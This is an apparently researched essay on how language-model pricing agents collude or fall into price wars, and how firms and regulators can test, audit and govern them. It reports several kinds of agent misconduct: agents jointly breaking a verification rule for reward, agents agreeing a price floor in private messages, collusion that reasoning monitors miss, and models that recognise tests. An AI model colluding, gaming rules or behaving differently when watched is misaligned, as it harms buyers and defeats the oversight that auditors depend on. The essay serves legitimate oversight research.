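*Institutional AI* combined public rules with penalties the agents could foresee. An ordinary program checked for firms changing output together, firms producing suspiciously similar amounts, one firm dominating a product, and a firm specialising in one product. A violation first brought a warning. Continued violations brought fines of 35, 75 and then 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and finally a temporary suspension. Firms could earn back their good standing, and every prompt showed both firms' current status.

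With these rules, 5.6 per cent of runs ended in severe market division, compared with 50 per cent without them and 44 per cent with the written ban alone. The average score improved in all six pairings, including the three that mixed models from different companies. The program intervened in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

The incentives help explain why the fines worked. The price of each product is 100 minus half of that product's total output. Each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and the costs are reversed for its rival. If the firms compete, both products sell for about 63.3 and each firm earns 1,444 per round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product and charges the monopoly price of 70, each earns 1,800. Dividing the market therefore earns each firm an extra 356 per round, but the smallest fine, 35 per cent, would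 cost it 630. Even that fine makes division unprofitable if the program imposes it in more than about 56 per cent of rounds.

But prices can be low even when firms divide the market. *Institutional AI* repeats a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which firms often made about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. This counts as severe division, but with 85 units of each product on sale, the price is 57.5, which is below the competitive level.

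The profits raise the same doubt. The paper gets its large "excess" profits by comparing the profit from a whole run with competitive profit for a single round. Without governance, the two firms earned an average of 79,829 per run, about what competing firms would earn in 28 rounds. If the runs lasted more than 28 rounds, as the original 50-round experiment did, the firms said to be colluding earned less than competing firms would have. The rules clearly reduced specialisation, but buyers may not have paid less as a result.

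The rules could also do harm. A firm that specialises in the product it makes more cheaply may be doing so for efficiency rather than collusion. The test for simultaneous changes doesn't distinguish firms that cut output together from firms that expand it together, as they would in a price war. Suspending one firm also leaves the other with no rival. If the remaining firm maximised its current profit within its limit of 100 units, it would charge 72.5 for one product and 77.5 for the other until the suspension ended.

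### Wiping memory or replacing an agent

The remedies so far change the incentives or instructions of agents that keep their memories. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether existing collusion survives a change of reward, partner or memory. Instead of setting prices, two agents each checked a piece of code, exchanged short messages, and then accepted or rejected each other's work.

A rule allowed an agent to accept only after reading its partner's complete log. The log never fitted into the messages, so accepting always broke the rule, but it usually earned a reward. Cahyono saved the histories of 15 pairs per model once both agents had accepted in two episodes, then resumed each history under different conditions. The table gives the percentage of later episodes in which both agents broke the rule.

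| Change to the saved pair | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| One agent replaced, reward stopped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
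| Both memories wiped, reward continues | 12 | 79 | 16 |
| Both memories wiped, reward stopped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ending the reward usually wasn't enough to stop the collusion, because the agents' records still contained their earlier decisions and the reasons for them. Replacing one agent stopped joint violations only if the reward had also ended. Even then, the remaining agent kept accepting unverified work in 56 to 99 per cent of its decisions, depending on the model. If the reward continued, the pair often began colluding again, even when the replacement was a different model.

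Deleting only part of the memory also usually failed. Cahyono removed either the messages, the private reflections or the reasons for past verdicts, and collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and deletion. The most reliable remedy was to make the rule possible to follow by ensuring that complete logs fit into the messages. The agents then accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

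These results may not carry over to prices. Wiping a code checker's memory restores good behaviour because a fresh checker follows the rule and rejects the work. A fresh pricing agent, however, doesn't compete by default. Lee's Claude and Gemini agents, for example, opened far above the competitive price, so wiping their memories could send prices back up. Cahyono tried a pricing market and a double auction in pilot runs but abandoned them for this reason.

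Wiping memory might help more in a price war, because an agent with no record of a rival's price cut would have nothing to retaliate against. But the agent would also forget what it had learned about demand. In the test by Fish and colleagues, losing its notes made GPT-4 worse at finding the monopoly price.

Cahyono's most successful remedy was to fix the cause, which suggests a simpler step for sellers that price below cost. Telling them their unit cost, which some may never have received, could prevent sustained losses without encouraging them to keep prices high.

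### Refusing to sell below cost

Karten and colleagues tested a direct remedy for price wars. They told some of the five firms to keep their prices above unit cost whatever their competitors did, and to review the days on which they and the market had done best. The paper calls the firms given these instructions "stabilising firms".

The remedy worked when each buyer saw only one firm. With three stabilising firms out of five, bankruptcies fell to between 13 and 20 per cent, depending on the model. When buyers compared three firms, the rate with Gemini fell to 7 per cent only when all five were stabilising firms. With GPT-5.4, the rate was 67 per cent with no stabilising firms and above 80 per cent with three. When buyers compared all five firms, at least 65 per cent of firms went bankrupt with every model, even when all five had the stabilising instruction. Each combination had only three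 runs.

A firm that holds its price while others undercut it loses customers but still pays its overhead, which may explain why partial adoption didn't help GPT-5.4. The failures with five stabilising firms are harder to explain. A price slightly above unit cost may not cover overhead, and a firm can also lose money by buying stock it doesn't sell.

In the stable markets, prices averaged 1.45 to 2.69 times unit cost. If 50 buyers each bought one unit a day, a markup of about 20 per cent would cover the overhead, but not tax or unsold stock. The top of that range therefore looks high, and Karten and colleagues don't compare the prices with a competitive benchmark.

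They also trained a small open model on market outcomes, and it scored higher than all the commercial models they tested. Their score rewards solvency, stable prices, resistance to fraud, surviving firms and profit. It does not directly penalize high prices, so a stable cartel could also score well.

A firm can enforce a minimum price more reliably with ordinary software that rejects any price below the firm's unit cost. This requires no agreement with rivals and would have prevented the Llama sellers' losses. It would not have helped GPT-5-mini, whose price of 1.04 was already above cost.

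A single minimum price for the whole market is riskier. If a regulator set one at 1.60 in the standard market, sellers would gain about 10 per round in total and buyers would lose about 12, compared with the competitive price. The regulator would in effect be enforcing the kind of price floor that Anthropic's agents agreed on in their private messages.

### Price ceilings and slower repricing

A maximum price addresses the opposite failure, in which prices climb too high. It would have stopped the two booksellers on Amazon long before the price reached $23 million. It can also help sellers who are stuck above the monopoly price. If a ceiling brought the patient GPT-5-mini pair down from 2.31 to 2.00, each seller's profit would rise from about 24 to 33, and the buyers' gain from about 11 to 27.

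Sellers may treat a price ceiling as the price to charge, as a Gemini agent did in one of the anchor-and-harvest runs by Bichler and colleagues. A ceiling near the monopoly price can therefore prevent absurd prices while helping sellers collude.

Limiting how often sellers may change prices would slow a spiral without changing where it leads, so the extra time is useful only if somebody is watching the prices. If the two booksellers had repriced weekly instead of daily, their textbook would have taken about a year to pass $23 million, instead of 51 days.

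Slower repricing also delays punishment, so in theory it should make collusion harder, but the effect is small for patient firms. Suppose a seller in the standard market could undercut its rival for a year before the rival was allowed to respond with a permanent price war. The threat of that price war would still deter any seller that valued profit next year at more than 39 per cent of the same profit this year.

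It's unclear from the experiments how language model agents would react to a limit on how often they can reprice. Bichler and colleagues' agents moved towards the competitive price when they acted every 25 or 50 rounds, but they also saw summaries instead of the full price history. Slower repricing might matter most for a model such as GPT-5.2, which planned to match price cuts immediately in Tran and Yu's tests. It would do less to lower prices that stay high through inertia, and sellers could be stuck selling at a loss if they had to wait before raising their prices.

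### Rankings that reward price cuts

Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), as described by Keppo and colleagues, found that an online marketplace can destabilise collusion between pricing algorithms by showing cheaper sellers more prominently, which steers demand towards them. They studied Q-learning algorithms, and nobody seems to have repeated the work with language models.

Two experiments suggest that a strong ranking could fail to lower prices among one group of agents and drive another into a ruinous price war. Full-history Gemini agents kept prices high even in Bichler and colleagues' main market, where the cheapest seller gets every customer, the most extreme ranking possible. In *Agent Bazaar*, letting buyers compare more sellers led to more bankruptcies.

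Theory also suggests that sending all customers to the cheapest seller may not stop patient firms from colluding. It raises the discount factor needed to sustain the monopoly price from 0.39 to about one half, which a patient firm easily exceeds. A marketplace could make undercutting more attractive by keeping a seller at the top for some time after it cuts its price, so that a rival couldn't immediately cancel the advantage by matching the cut. But the longer the advantage lasted, the more a price war would cost the losing sellers.

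### When to call a person

A firm can also limit its own losses by having the program stop the agent and alert an employee once losses reach a set amount. Two Llama sellers that each lost 23 per round would have reached a limit of 100 in the fifth round. The losses have to include overhead, or the limit would never stop an agent that earns 2 per round when that doesn't cover the shop's rent.

A loss limit won't detect a cartel, because colluding sellers make healthy profits. If employees step in only when prices are low, their corrections will tend to push prices up. A second alert for unusually high prices or margins would catch some overpricing, but a firm has little incentive to set the threshold low enough to detect profitable collusion.

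The employee also has to fix whatever caused the spiral, or it can restart, as it apparently did with the Amazon textbook. With language model agents, it could restart if the employee corrects the price but leaves the old plan in the agent's notes. The employee should also not call the rival firm to agree on prices, because that would create a cartel.

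## How can a deployed agent market be tested?

Before a firm lets an agent set real prices, it can run the agent in a simulated market. Language model agents suit such tests better than people do, because a tester can rewind a run to any earlier point, change one thing and see what happens, as Fish and colleagues point out. The steps below combine methods from the pricing experiments. Nobody seems to have published a test of a real deployment that uses all of them.

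### Copy the deployment and calculate the benchmarks

The tester has to copy everything around the model, because changing what the agent sees can move prices from near monopoly to near cost. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditing the prompt and the underlying model is not enough. They give each of their set-ups a code for its form of output, the history the agent sees and how often it acts. The full-history agent is P-R-1, for example, and the 25-round summary agent is D-S-25. These codes leave out the prompt, the notes and the list of allowed prices, which a tester should also record, along with the exact model version and any software that checks the price afterwards.

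The version matters because providers withdraw old models. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) tried to repeat the GPT-4 pricing experiment, but the original model was no longer available. With a similar prompt, GPT-5-mini charged the competitive price from most starting points. Yet in the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, two patient GPT-5-mini sellers charged an average of 2.31, far above the monopoly price. A test result therefore holds only for one version in one set-up, and the firm has to repeat the test after an update.

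The tester next needs to calculate the competitive and monopoly prices, which depend on demand. In a simulation the demand formula is known, but a real shop has to estimate demand, for instance by varying its prices at random for a few weeks. Small errors in that estimate can make normal competition look like collusion. Suppose the tester assumes that $\mu$, which measures how different the products are, is 0.25 when it is really 0.30. The tester will calculate a competitive price of 1.47, when the true one is 1.55. Two sellers who compete normally will earn 24.6 each, and the tester will give them a collusion index of 0.20. It makes sense to repeat the calculation for every plausible demand estimate and to ignore differences smaller than the resulting spread.

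### Choose opponents and count the runs

The agent should face copies of itself, agents built on other companies' models, and simple programs. A program that always charges the monopoly price tests whether the agent can find the best response, which is 1.66 in the standard market. An agent that stays at the monopoly price of 1.92 against this program may be searching badly rather than colluding. A program that always undercuts by a cent tests whether the agent will follow a rival below cost. Starting prices should also vary, because Luo and colleagues' GPT-5-mini agent kept prices high when the market began with high prices.

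To compare two set-ups, the tester needs enough runs of each. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the collusion index between runs and $d$ is the smallest difference worth detecting, the usual rule of thumb is

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

runs per arm, where an arm is one version of the set-up. This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the 5 per cent significance level. With a standard deviation of 0.3 and a difference of 0.15, $n$ is 64. The rule counts runs and not rounds, since the rounds within a run depend on each other. With two agents and 300 rounds, 64 runs take 38,400 calls to the model.

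Few published experiments come close to this. Lee and Park ran each condition of their three-seller markets three times, and the standard deviation ranged from 0.01 to 0.69. With a standard deviation of 0.3, three runs per condition are enough to reliably detect only a difference of about 0.9, which is almost the whole distance from competition to monopoly. With the 0.69 found for Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the neutral prompt, detecting a difference of 0.15 would take about 340 runs per condition.

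Rare disasters need to be counted separately. If none of 64 runs ends in a price war below cost, the true rate could still be as high as 4.6 per cent.

### Force a price cut

Average prices don't show why prices are high, so the tester should also force a one-round price cut in one copy of the settled market, as Tran and Yu did, and leave a second copy unchanged. Suppose both sellers had settled at 1.80 and the tester cuts one seller's price by 10 per cent, to 1.62. If the rival charges 1.80 in the unchanged copy, its next price in the altered copy might mean the following.

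| Rival's next price | Share of the cut followed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.80 | 0 | It ignores the cut or can't see it |
| 1.73 | 0.4 | It responds much as a seller maximising current profit would |
| 1.62 | 1.0 | It matches the cut |
| 1.50 | 1.7 | It escalates |

Because a model's answers vary, the tester should repeat this many times from each of several saved markets. Both copies should then run for about 50 more rounds. If prices return to 1.80, the agents can recover from a mistake. If they stay low, one odd price could start a lasting price war. The tester should also compare the cutter's total profit in the two copies. If the cutter earned more in the copy where it cut its price, the reply would not deter a cut.

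A forced price increase is a useful control. If the rival lowers its price after an increase as well as after a cut, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's Q-learning sellers did, its response to the cut may not be punishment.

### Remove one part at a time and set alarms

The tester can then rerun the market without messages, without the agents' notes, or without rivals' prices, to find out which of these keeps prices high or drives them down. Comparing each of these three arms with the full set-up increases the chance of at least one false positive. A stricter significance threshold corrects for this but raises the number of runs needed per arm from 64 to about 85.

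Removing one part may change little if another can do the same job. Anthropic's agents kept matching prices through a public board after losing their private channel, so an arm that lacks all three is worth adding. Removing an agent's notes can also make it worse at finding a good price, so the tester should repeat the competence check in each arm before concluding that lower profits mean less collusion.

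Once the agent is in use, the firm needs alarms for prices both above and below the competitive level. These should cover prices as well as the collusion index, because the index is 0 when both sellers charge 2.35. In the standard market, the best-response formula gives prices between 1.25 and about 1.80, the best price for a seller with no rival. A price outside that range can't be maximising current profit, so it calls for an immediate check.

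Two sellers could still collude at 1.70 without setting off either alarm. A slower alarm could catch this by comparing the average price over many rounds with the average from tests against competitive sellers. If the firm sets that alarm at two standard deviations in either direction and checks it daily, it should expect about 17 false alarms a year. At three standard deviations, it should expect about one but will miss smaller overcharges.

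### Let the firms choose their agents

The tests so far take each firm's set-up as given, but a firm will replace a set-up that earns too little. Luo and colleagues therefore built a test in two stages. Each firm first chooses a starting policy and a rule for adapting it, and the two choices then play each other for a limited time. They simulate every pairing, tabulate the profits, and look for pairs in which neither firm would want to change its own choice. If those pairs lead to high prices, collusion can result from ordinary product choice.

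The first experiments used Q-learning. Training in 500 games produced 1,000 pricing policies, which were sorted by how much each earned with its training partner and how much it earned against an opponent playing the best response to it. Firms could choose a policy that colluded less, one that colluded but that rivals could exploit, or one that colluded robustly, and they also chose how quickly the policy would adapt.

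Two firms with equal costs could settle on policies that adapted quickly but were exploitable, with a collusion index of about 0.7 after 10,000 rounds (about three months if sellers reprice every 15 minutes). When one firm's cost was 1 and the other's 0.8, collusion disappeared because the low-cost firm did better with a competitive policy. Calvano and colleagues had found an index of 0.76 with an even larger cost difference, but their sellers couldn't choose their algorithms.

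For language models, the price history in the prompt set the starting policy. An agent built on GPT-5-mini was given either no history or a record of earlier play against one of three opponents: a copy of itself, a Q-learning seller that colluded robustly, or a program that copied its opponent's last move. Some prompts also included advice to predict the rival's strategy and respond to it, or to prepare for a rival that would do the same.

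Luo and colleagues compared six combinations of play history and advice. Two were stable choices, and both led to profits close to the monopoly level. One combined the history of play against the copying program with advice to predict the rival. The other used the history of play against the Q-learning seller and no advice. An agent with neither history nor advice could exploit an agent using the first combination, but it would have earned more by adopting that combination itself and cooperating.

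A firm that chooses whichever prompt earns the most profit could end up with a colluding agent without asking for one. The firm might only have pasted in records from a market where prices happened to be high. A test of the vendor's default settings would miss this, so the tester should also run the agent with any history that the firm is likely to supply.

The evidence for language models is limited, though. The agents played only 50 rounds, which would take half a day at the same repricing speed, and chose from four prices, roughly 1.25, 1.47, 1.70 and 1.92. Coordinating is easy with so few prices, and a price war can't go below 1.25.

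### Audit live prices for regret

A simulation can't cover every situation an agent will meet in use. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes auditing the agent's real sales records instead. The audit measures how much more the seller could have earned by changing its prices while its rivals' prices stayed the same. A seller passes if it was already close to its best response, whatever its rivals did.

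The measure is calibrated regret. The auditor takes all the rounds in which the seller charged one particular price, finds the single replacement that would have earned the most in those rounds, and repeats this for every price the seller used. If $\sigma$ now stands for a rule that replaces each price with another, and $u_t(p)$ is the profit that price $p$ would have earned in round $t$, the regret per round is

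$$\max_\sigma \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[u_t(\sigma(p_t))-u_t(p_t)\bigr].$$

In the standard market, where the demand formula is known, the regret of two sellers who always charge the same price is easy to calculate.

| Both charge | Profit each | Best alternative | Profit from it | Regret | Unit cost that would justify the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.92 | 33.75 | 1.66 | 41.17 | 7.42 | 1.53 |
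| 1.80 | 32.66 | 1.61 | 36.36 | 3.70 | 1.38 |
| 1.47 | 22.29 | 1.47 | 22.29 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.04 | 1.98 | 1.33 | 7.75 | 5.77 | 0.55 |

Regret is high in both cartels and price wars, so the same audit can detect either. The last column shows how a seller could still pass the audit. An auditor who does not know the seller's cost uses whichever plausible cost is most favourable to the seller. If the plausible range extends to 1.38, two sellers colluding at 1.80 with a true cost of 1 will pass. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, found the same effect with simulated Q-learning sellers, whose high prices passed once the allowed cost range was wide enough. A regulator would then have to investigate what the product really costs.

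A simpler measure would compare the seller's profit with the profit from the best single price, but it can miss collusion. In an example from Hartline, Long and Zhang, one seller can tell which buyers have little to spend. It charges them 0.30 and joins its rival in charging everyone else a collusive 0.66. No single price would earn more than this mixture, so the simpler measure shows no regret. Calibrated regret is calculated separately for the rounds priced at 0.66, and it is positive because 0.60 would have earned more in those rounds.

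### How much data does the audit need?

Sales records show how much a seller sold at the price it charged, but not how much it would have sold at other prices. The 2024 audit solves this by requiring the seller to choose prices partly at random. The seller logs the probability of each price, the price it drew and the quantity sold. If it charges a certain price in 5 per cent of rounds and sells 40 units in one of them, the auditor divides 40 by 0.05 and counts 800 for that round, and counts zero for rounds with other prices. On average this gives the right demand at that price, but the estimate is very noisy.

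Hartline, Long and Zhang calculate how many rounds are enough. With $k$ price levels, a highest price of $\bar p$, a minimum probability $\underline{\pi}$ for each price, a regret target of $\bar r$ and an error rate of $\alpha$, the number is

$$T = 2\log\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{k\bar p}{\bar r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\underline{\pi}}+1\right)^2.$$

With four prices, a minimum probability of 5 per cent, 95 per cent confidence and a target of 0.1 on a scale where the highest price is 1, the formula gives about 9 million rounds. A seller that reprices every 15 minutes would need about 260 years to complete them.

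Even that target is too loose to fail two sellers charging the monopoly price in the standard market. Their regret is only about 0.04 on this scale, and the test passes any seller whose regret is demonstrably below twice the target. A target strict enough to fail them would require roughly 250 million rounds. The formula gives a worst-case guarantee, so a better test could need far less data, but this one is impractical for an ordinary shop. It is easy to run in a simulation, because the tester already knows what every other price would have earned.

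The random prices also burden the seller. If it must charge each of four prices at random in 5 per cent of rounds, it prices at random in a fifth of them. The 2025 version relaxes this requirement by letting sellers leave some prices unused. For those prices, the auditor assumes the highest regret consistent with the records, and the seller passes if the result is still low.

A further problem is that most language model agents name one price and report no probabilities. Luo and colleagues estimated an agent's probabilities by sending it the same prompt 16 times. That works for common prices, but a price the agent chooses 5 per cent of the time would be missing from 44 per cent of such sets of 16.

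### High prices without threats

A regulator who looks only for threats, which in theory hold a cartel together, could miss some markets with high prices. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) prove in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that prices can stay near the monopoly level even when neither seller threatens the other and both are trying to maximise profit. One seller uses a learning algorithm guaranteed to earn at least about as much as the best fixed price would. The other draws its price from the same distribution in every round, whatever its rival does.

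For example, suppose production costs nothing, buyers will pay up to $1, and the cheaper seller gets every sale. The unresponsive seller draws its prices at random so that the chance of a price of at least $x$ dollars is $0.37/x$, for any $x$ from 0.37 to 1. The learner then earns an average of 37 cents a round whether it charges 50 cents and wins 74 per cent of the time or charges just under $1 and wins 37 per cent of the time. A tiny change to the distribution makes the higher price slightly better, so the learner settles there. The unresponsive seller then wins the other 63 per cent of rounds at an average price of 58 cents, so it also earns an average of 37 cents a round.

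Buyers pay 74 cents on average in a market where competition would bring the price close to zero. The learner has no better price to switch to. The other seller could try to win every round by charging slightly less than the learner, but the learner would then adapt and start undercutting. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that a pair like this can be an equilibrium in the choice of algorithms.

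A forced price cut would reveal no retaliation by the unresponsive seller, which can't react. The regret audit does better, but only if both sellers have to pass. The learner passes, but the unresponsive seller fails because, with the learner pricing near $1, it could have earned almost $1 per round instead of 37 cents. If both sellers' calibrated regret shrinks to zero, average prices become competitive. Auditing only the most sophisticated seller could therefore miss the one that fails.

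The proof doesn't show that language model agents behave this way, although Lee's Gemini and Claude sellers also kept prices high while rarely responding to a rival's price cuts.

### Can a monitor read the agents' reasoning?

Agents that write down their reasons seem to offer an easier test. Lee and Park examined whether those reasons match what the agents do. In their two-seller markets, a second model listed every causal claim in an agent's reasoning, such as that the competitor's price affects the agent's sales. Statistical tests on the market data then showed which variables helped predict which others. They scored how well the claimed links matched the statistical ones, with 1 being a perfect match.

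They also labelled each round competitive, cooperative or neutral in two ways, once by key words in the agent's reasoning and once by whether its price was below, above or close to the rival's last price. A gap of 0 means that both methods gave each label equally often.

| Model | Δ | Match between stated and actual links | Gap between stated and actual intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
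| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.20 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

Sonnet, with the highest prices, and Llama, with the lowest profits, score almost the same on how well their stated links match their actual ones. GPT-5 has the best score and still earned well above the competitive profit, so a regulator who investigated only agents with inaccurate reasoning would have overlooked it. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between collusion and accurate reasoning was −0.30, which is not statistically significant. But with so few models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.7 in either direction to be significant, so a moderate correlation is still possible.

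Lee and Park rightly conclude that reading an agent's reasoning can't be the only safeguard, but their paper's title goes further than the experiment in saying that such monitoring "cannot detect collusion". They measured whether the reasoning was accurate, not whether a monitor could pick out the colluding agents. When the Claude agents expressed cooperative intent, they tended to price cooperatively, so a careful reader might well have caught them. The measure of intent is also crude, because it counts two sellers who match each other at the monopoly price as neutral.

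The open models' outputs expressed no cooperative intent, and most of these models earned much less than the competitive profit. A monitor that checks only for signs of collusion would have flagged nothing, even when Llama's prices fell below cost.

### Agents that recognise a test

Lee and Park suggest probing agents with hypothetical moves by a competitor, but warn that an agent may change its reasoning once it detects the probe. Hartline, Long and Zhang raise the same worry about any simulated test and cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed cars to run cleaner during emissions tests. A language model can notice a test without being programmed to do so, as Claude models did in Vending-Bench.

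A tester can make agents less likely to suspect a simulation by building it from the firm's own records, with real product names, costs, dates and irregular sales. The tester can also search the agents' notes for remarks about tests or simulations, and compare runs that contain such remarks with runs that don't. A difference would be a warning, but a lack of remarks wouldn't prove that the agent suspected nothing.

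The firm can also run the forced cut in the real market, where nothing would identify a single lower price as a test to a rival's agent. This costs little. If both sellers charge 1.80, a 10 per cent cut to 1.62 raises the firm's profit for that round from 32.7 to 36.4. If both charge the competitive price, a 10 per cent cut lowers it from 22.3 to about 20. The firm can't run an unchanged copy of a real market for comparison, so it would have to repeat the cut on randomly chosen days and compare the prices the rival sets in reply with those it sets on other days.

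### Before and after adoption

Field data, unlike simulations, can show what happened to real customers. The best-known example is a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu. According to Hartline, Long and Zhang, prices rose substantially after both stations in a two-station market switched from manual to algorithmic pricing.

A study of this kind compares the change in adopters' margins with the change elsewhere. Suppose the margin rises from 8 to 11 cents a litre in markets where both stations adopt the software, and from 8 to 9 cents in similar markets without it. The estimated effect is 2 cents. Comparing adopters only with their own past would give 3 cents, because it would attribute to the software the 1-cent rise that also occurred without it.

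Even a good comparison doesn't establish why margins rose. Stations that expect demand to grow may be more likely to buy the software. The software may also raise margins by measuring demand better, even without a rival. Stations with no nearby competitor can help separate this effect from collusion, because they have nobody to collude with. If margins rise only where two adopters compete, weaker competition is the more likely explanation. Prices alone still can't show whether the algorithms punish each other, follow each other or have merely stopped searching.

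Nobody seems to have published such a study of language model pricing. The closest evidence comes from a 2026 paper by Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang, cited by Fish and colleagues. They found that AI pricing jobs had grown more than tenfold since 2010 as a share of all pricing jobs, and that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. But language models could not set prices for most of that period, and the faster growth in markups may partly reflect which firms chose to adopt AI pricing. For a proper study, researchers would need to know when each seller switched to a language model, which model and set-up it used, and what its rivals were using. Firms rarely publish any of this. A law firm quoted by Fish and colleagues advises clients not to disclose information about their pricing algorithms, because regulators might treat the disclosure as a signal to competitors.

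### What would a court ask?

The legal question in the US is whether competitors agreed, rather than the economist's question of whether prices are too high. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains that the law has long relied on banning secret deals and on competition to keep prices down. Hartline, Long and Zhang trace the court decisions from the 1930s and 1940s, when some rulings found illegal collusion without an explicit agreement, to 1993, when the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". Parallel prices can support a case only alongside other evidence that tends to rule out independent decisions. Part of the reason is that a court can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors are likely to react.

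Neither a high collusion index nor an agent that matches every price cut would prove an antitrust violation. Messages in which agents agree on a price floor would be much stronger evidence, so a tester should keep complete logs of the agents' messages. The tester should also check whether the software receives competitors' private data. In its 2024 lawsuit against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, the Justice Department alleged that landlords used the software to share confidential information and align their rents.

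European Union law covers a little more, because Article 101 of the EU's main treaty forbids "concerted practices" as well as agreements. Competitors can therefore break the law by knowingly coordinating without a formal deal. But a firm may still observe its rivals' prices and adapt to them independently, so the rule largely doesn't cover purely tacit collusion between agents.

Some US lawmakers have gone further. San Francisco restricted rent-setting algorithms in 2024, California and New York passed laws on pricing algorithms in 2025, and Congress has considered a bill. In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue that such rules are misguided where they try to suppress every exchange of information between algorithms. They prove that in some games, algorithms that learn well enough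 to eliminate calibrated regret can't avoid producing patterns that are useful to the other algorithms. A strict ban on such patterns could therefore outlaw the kind of learning that the regret audit rewards. But the proof relies on specially constructed games and assumes that algorithms shift gradually between options. It doesn't show that ordinary pricing markets have this problem, or that language models learn this way.

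Firms have a reason to test their agents even where the law on tacit collusion is unclear. In the 2026 speech mentioned earlier, Daniel Glad of the Justice Department said that a company has no serious compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works, and that "'the model did it' is not compliance." Testing can also create obligations, because a vendor whose own tests show prices above the competitive level can no longer claim that it didn't know. According to Hartline, Long and Zhang, current US standards already make it illegal for a vendor or marketplace to coordinate sellers on an algorithm that it knows will produce such prices.
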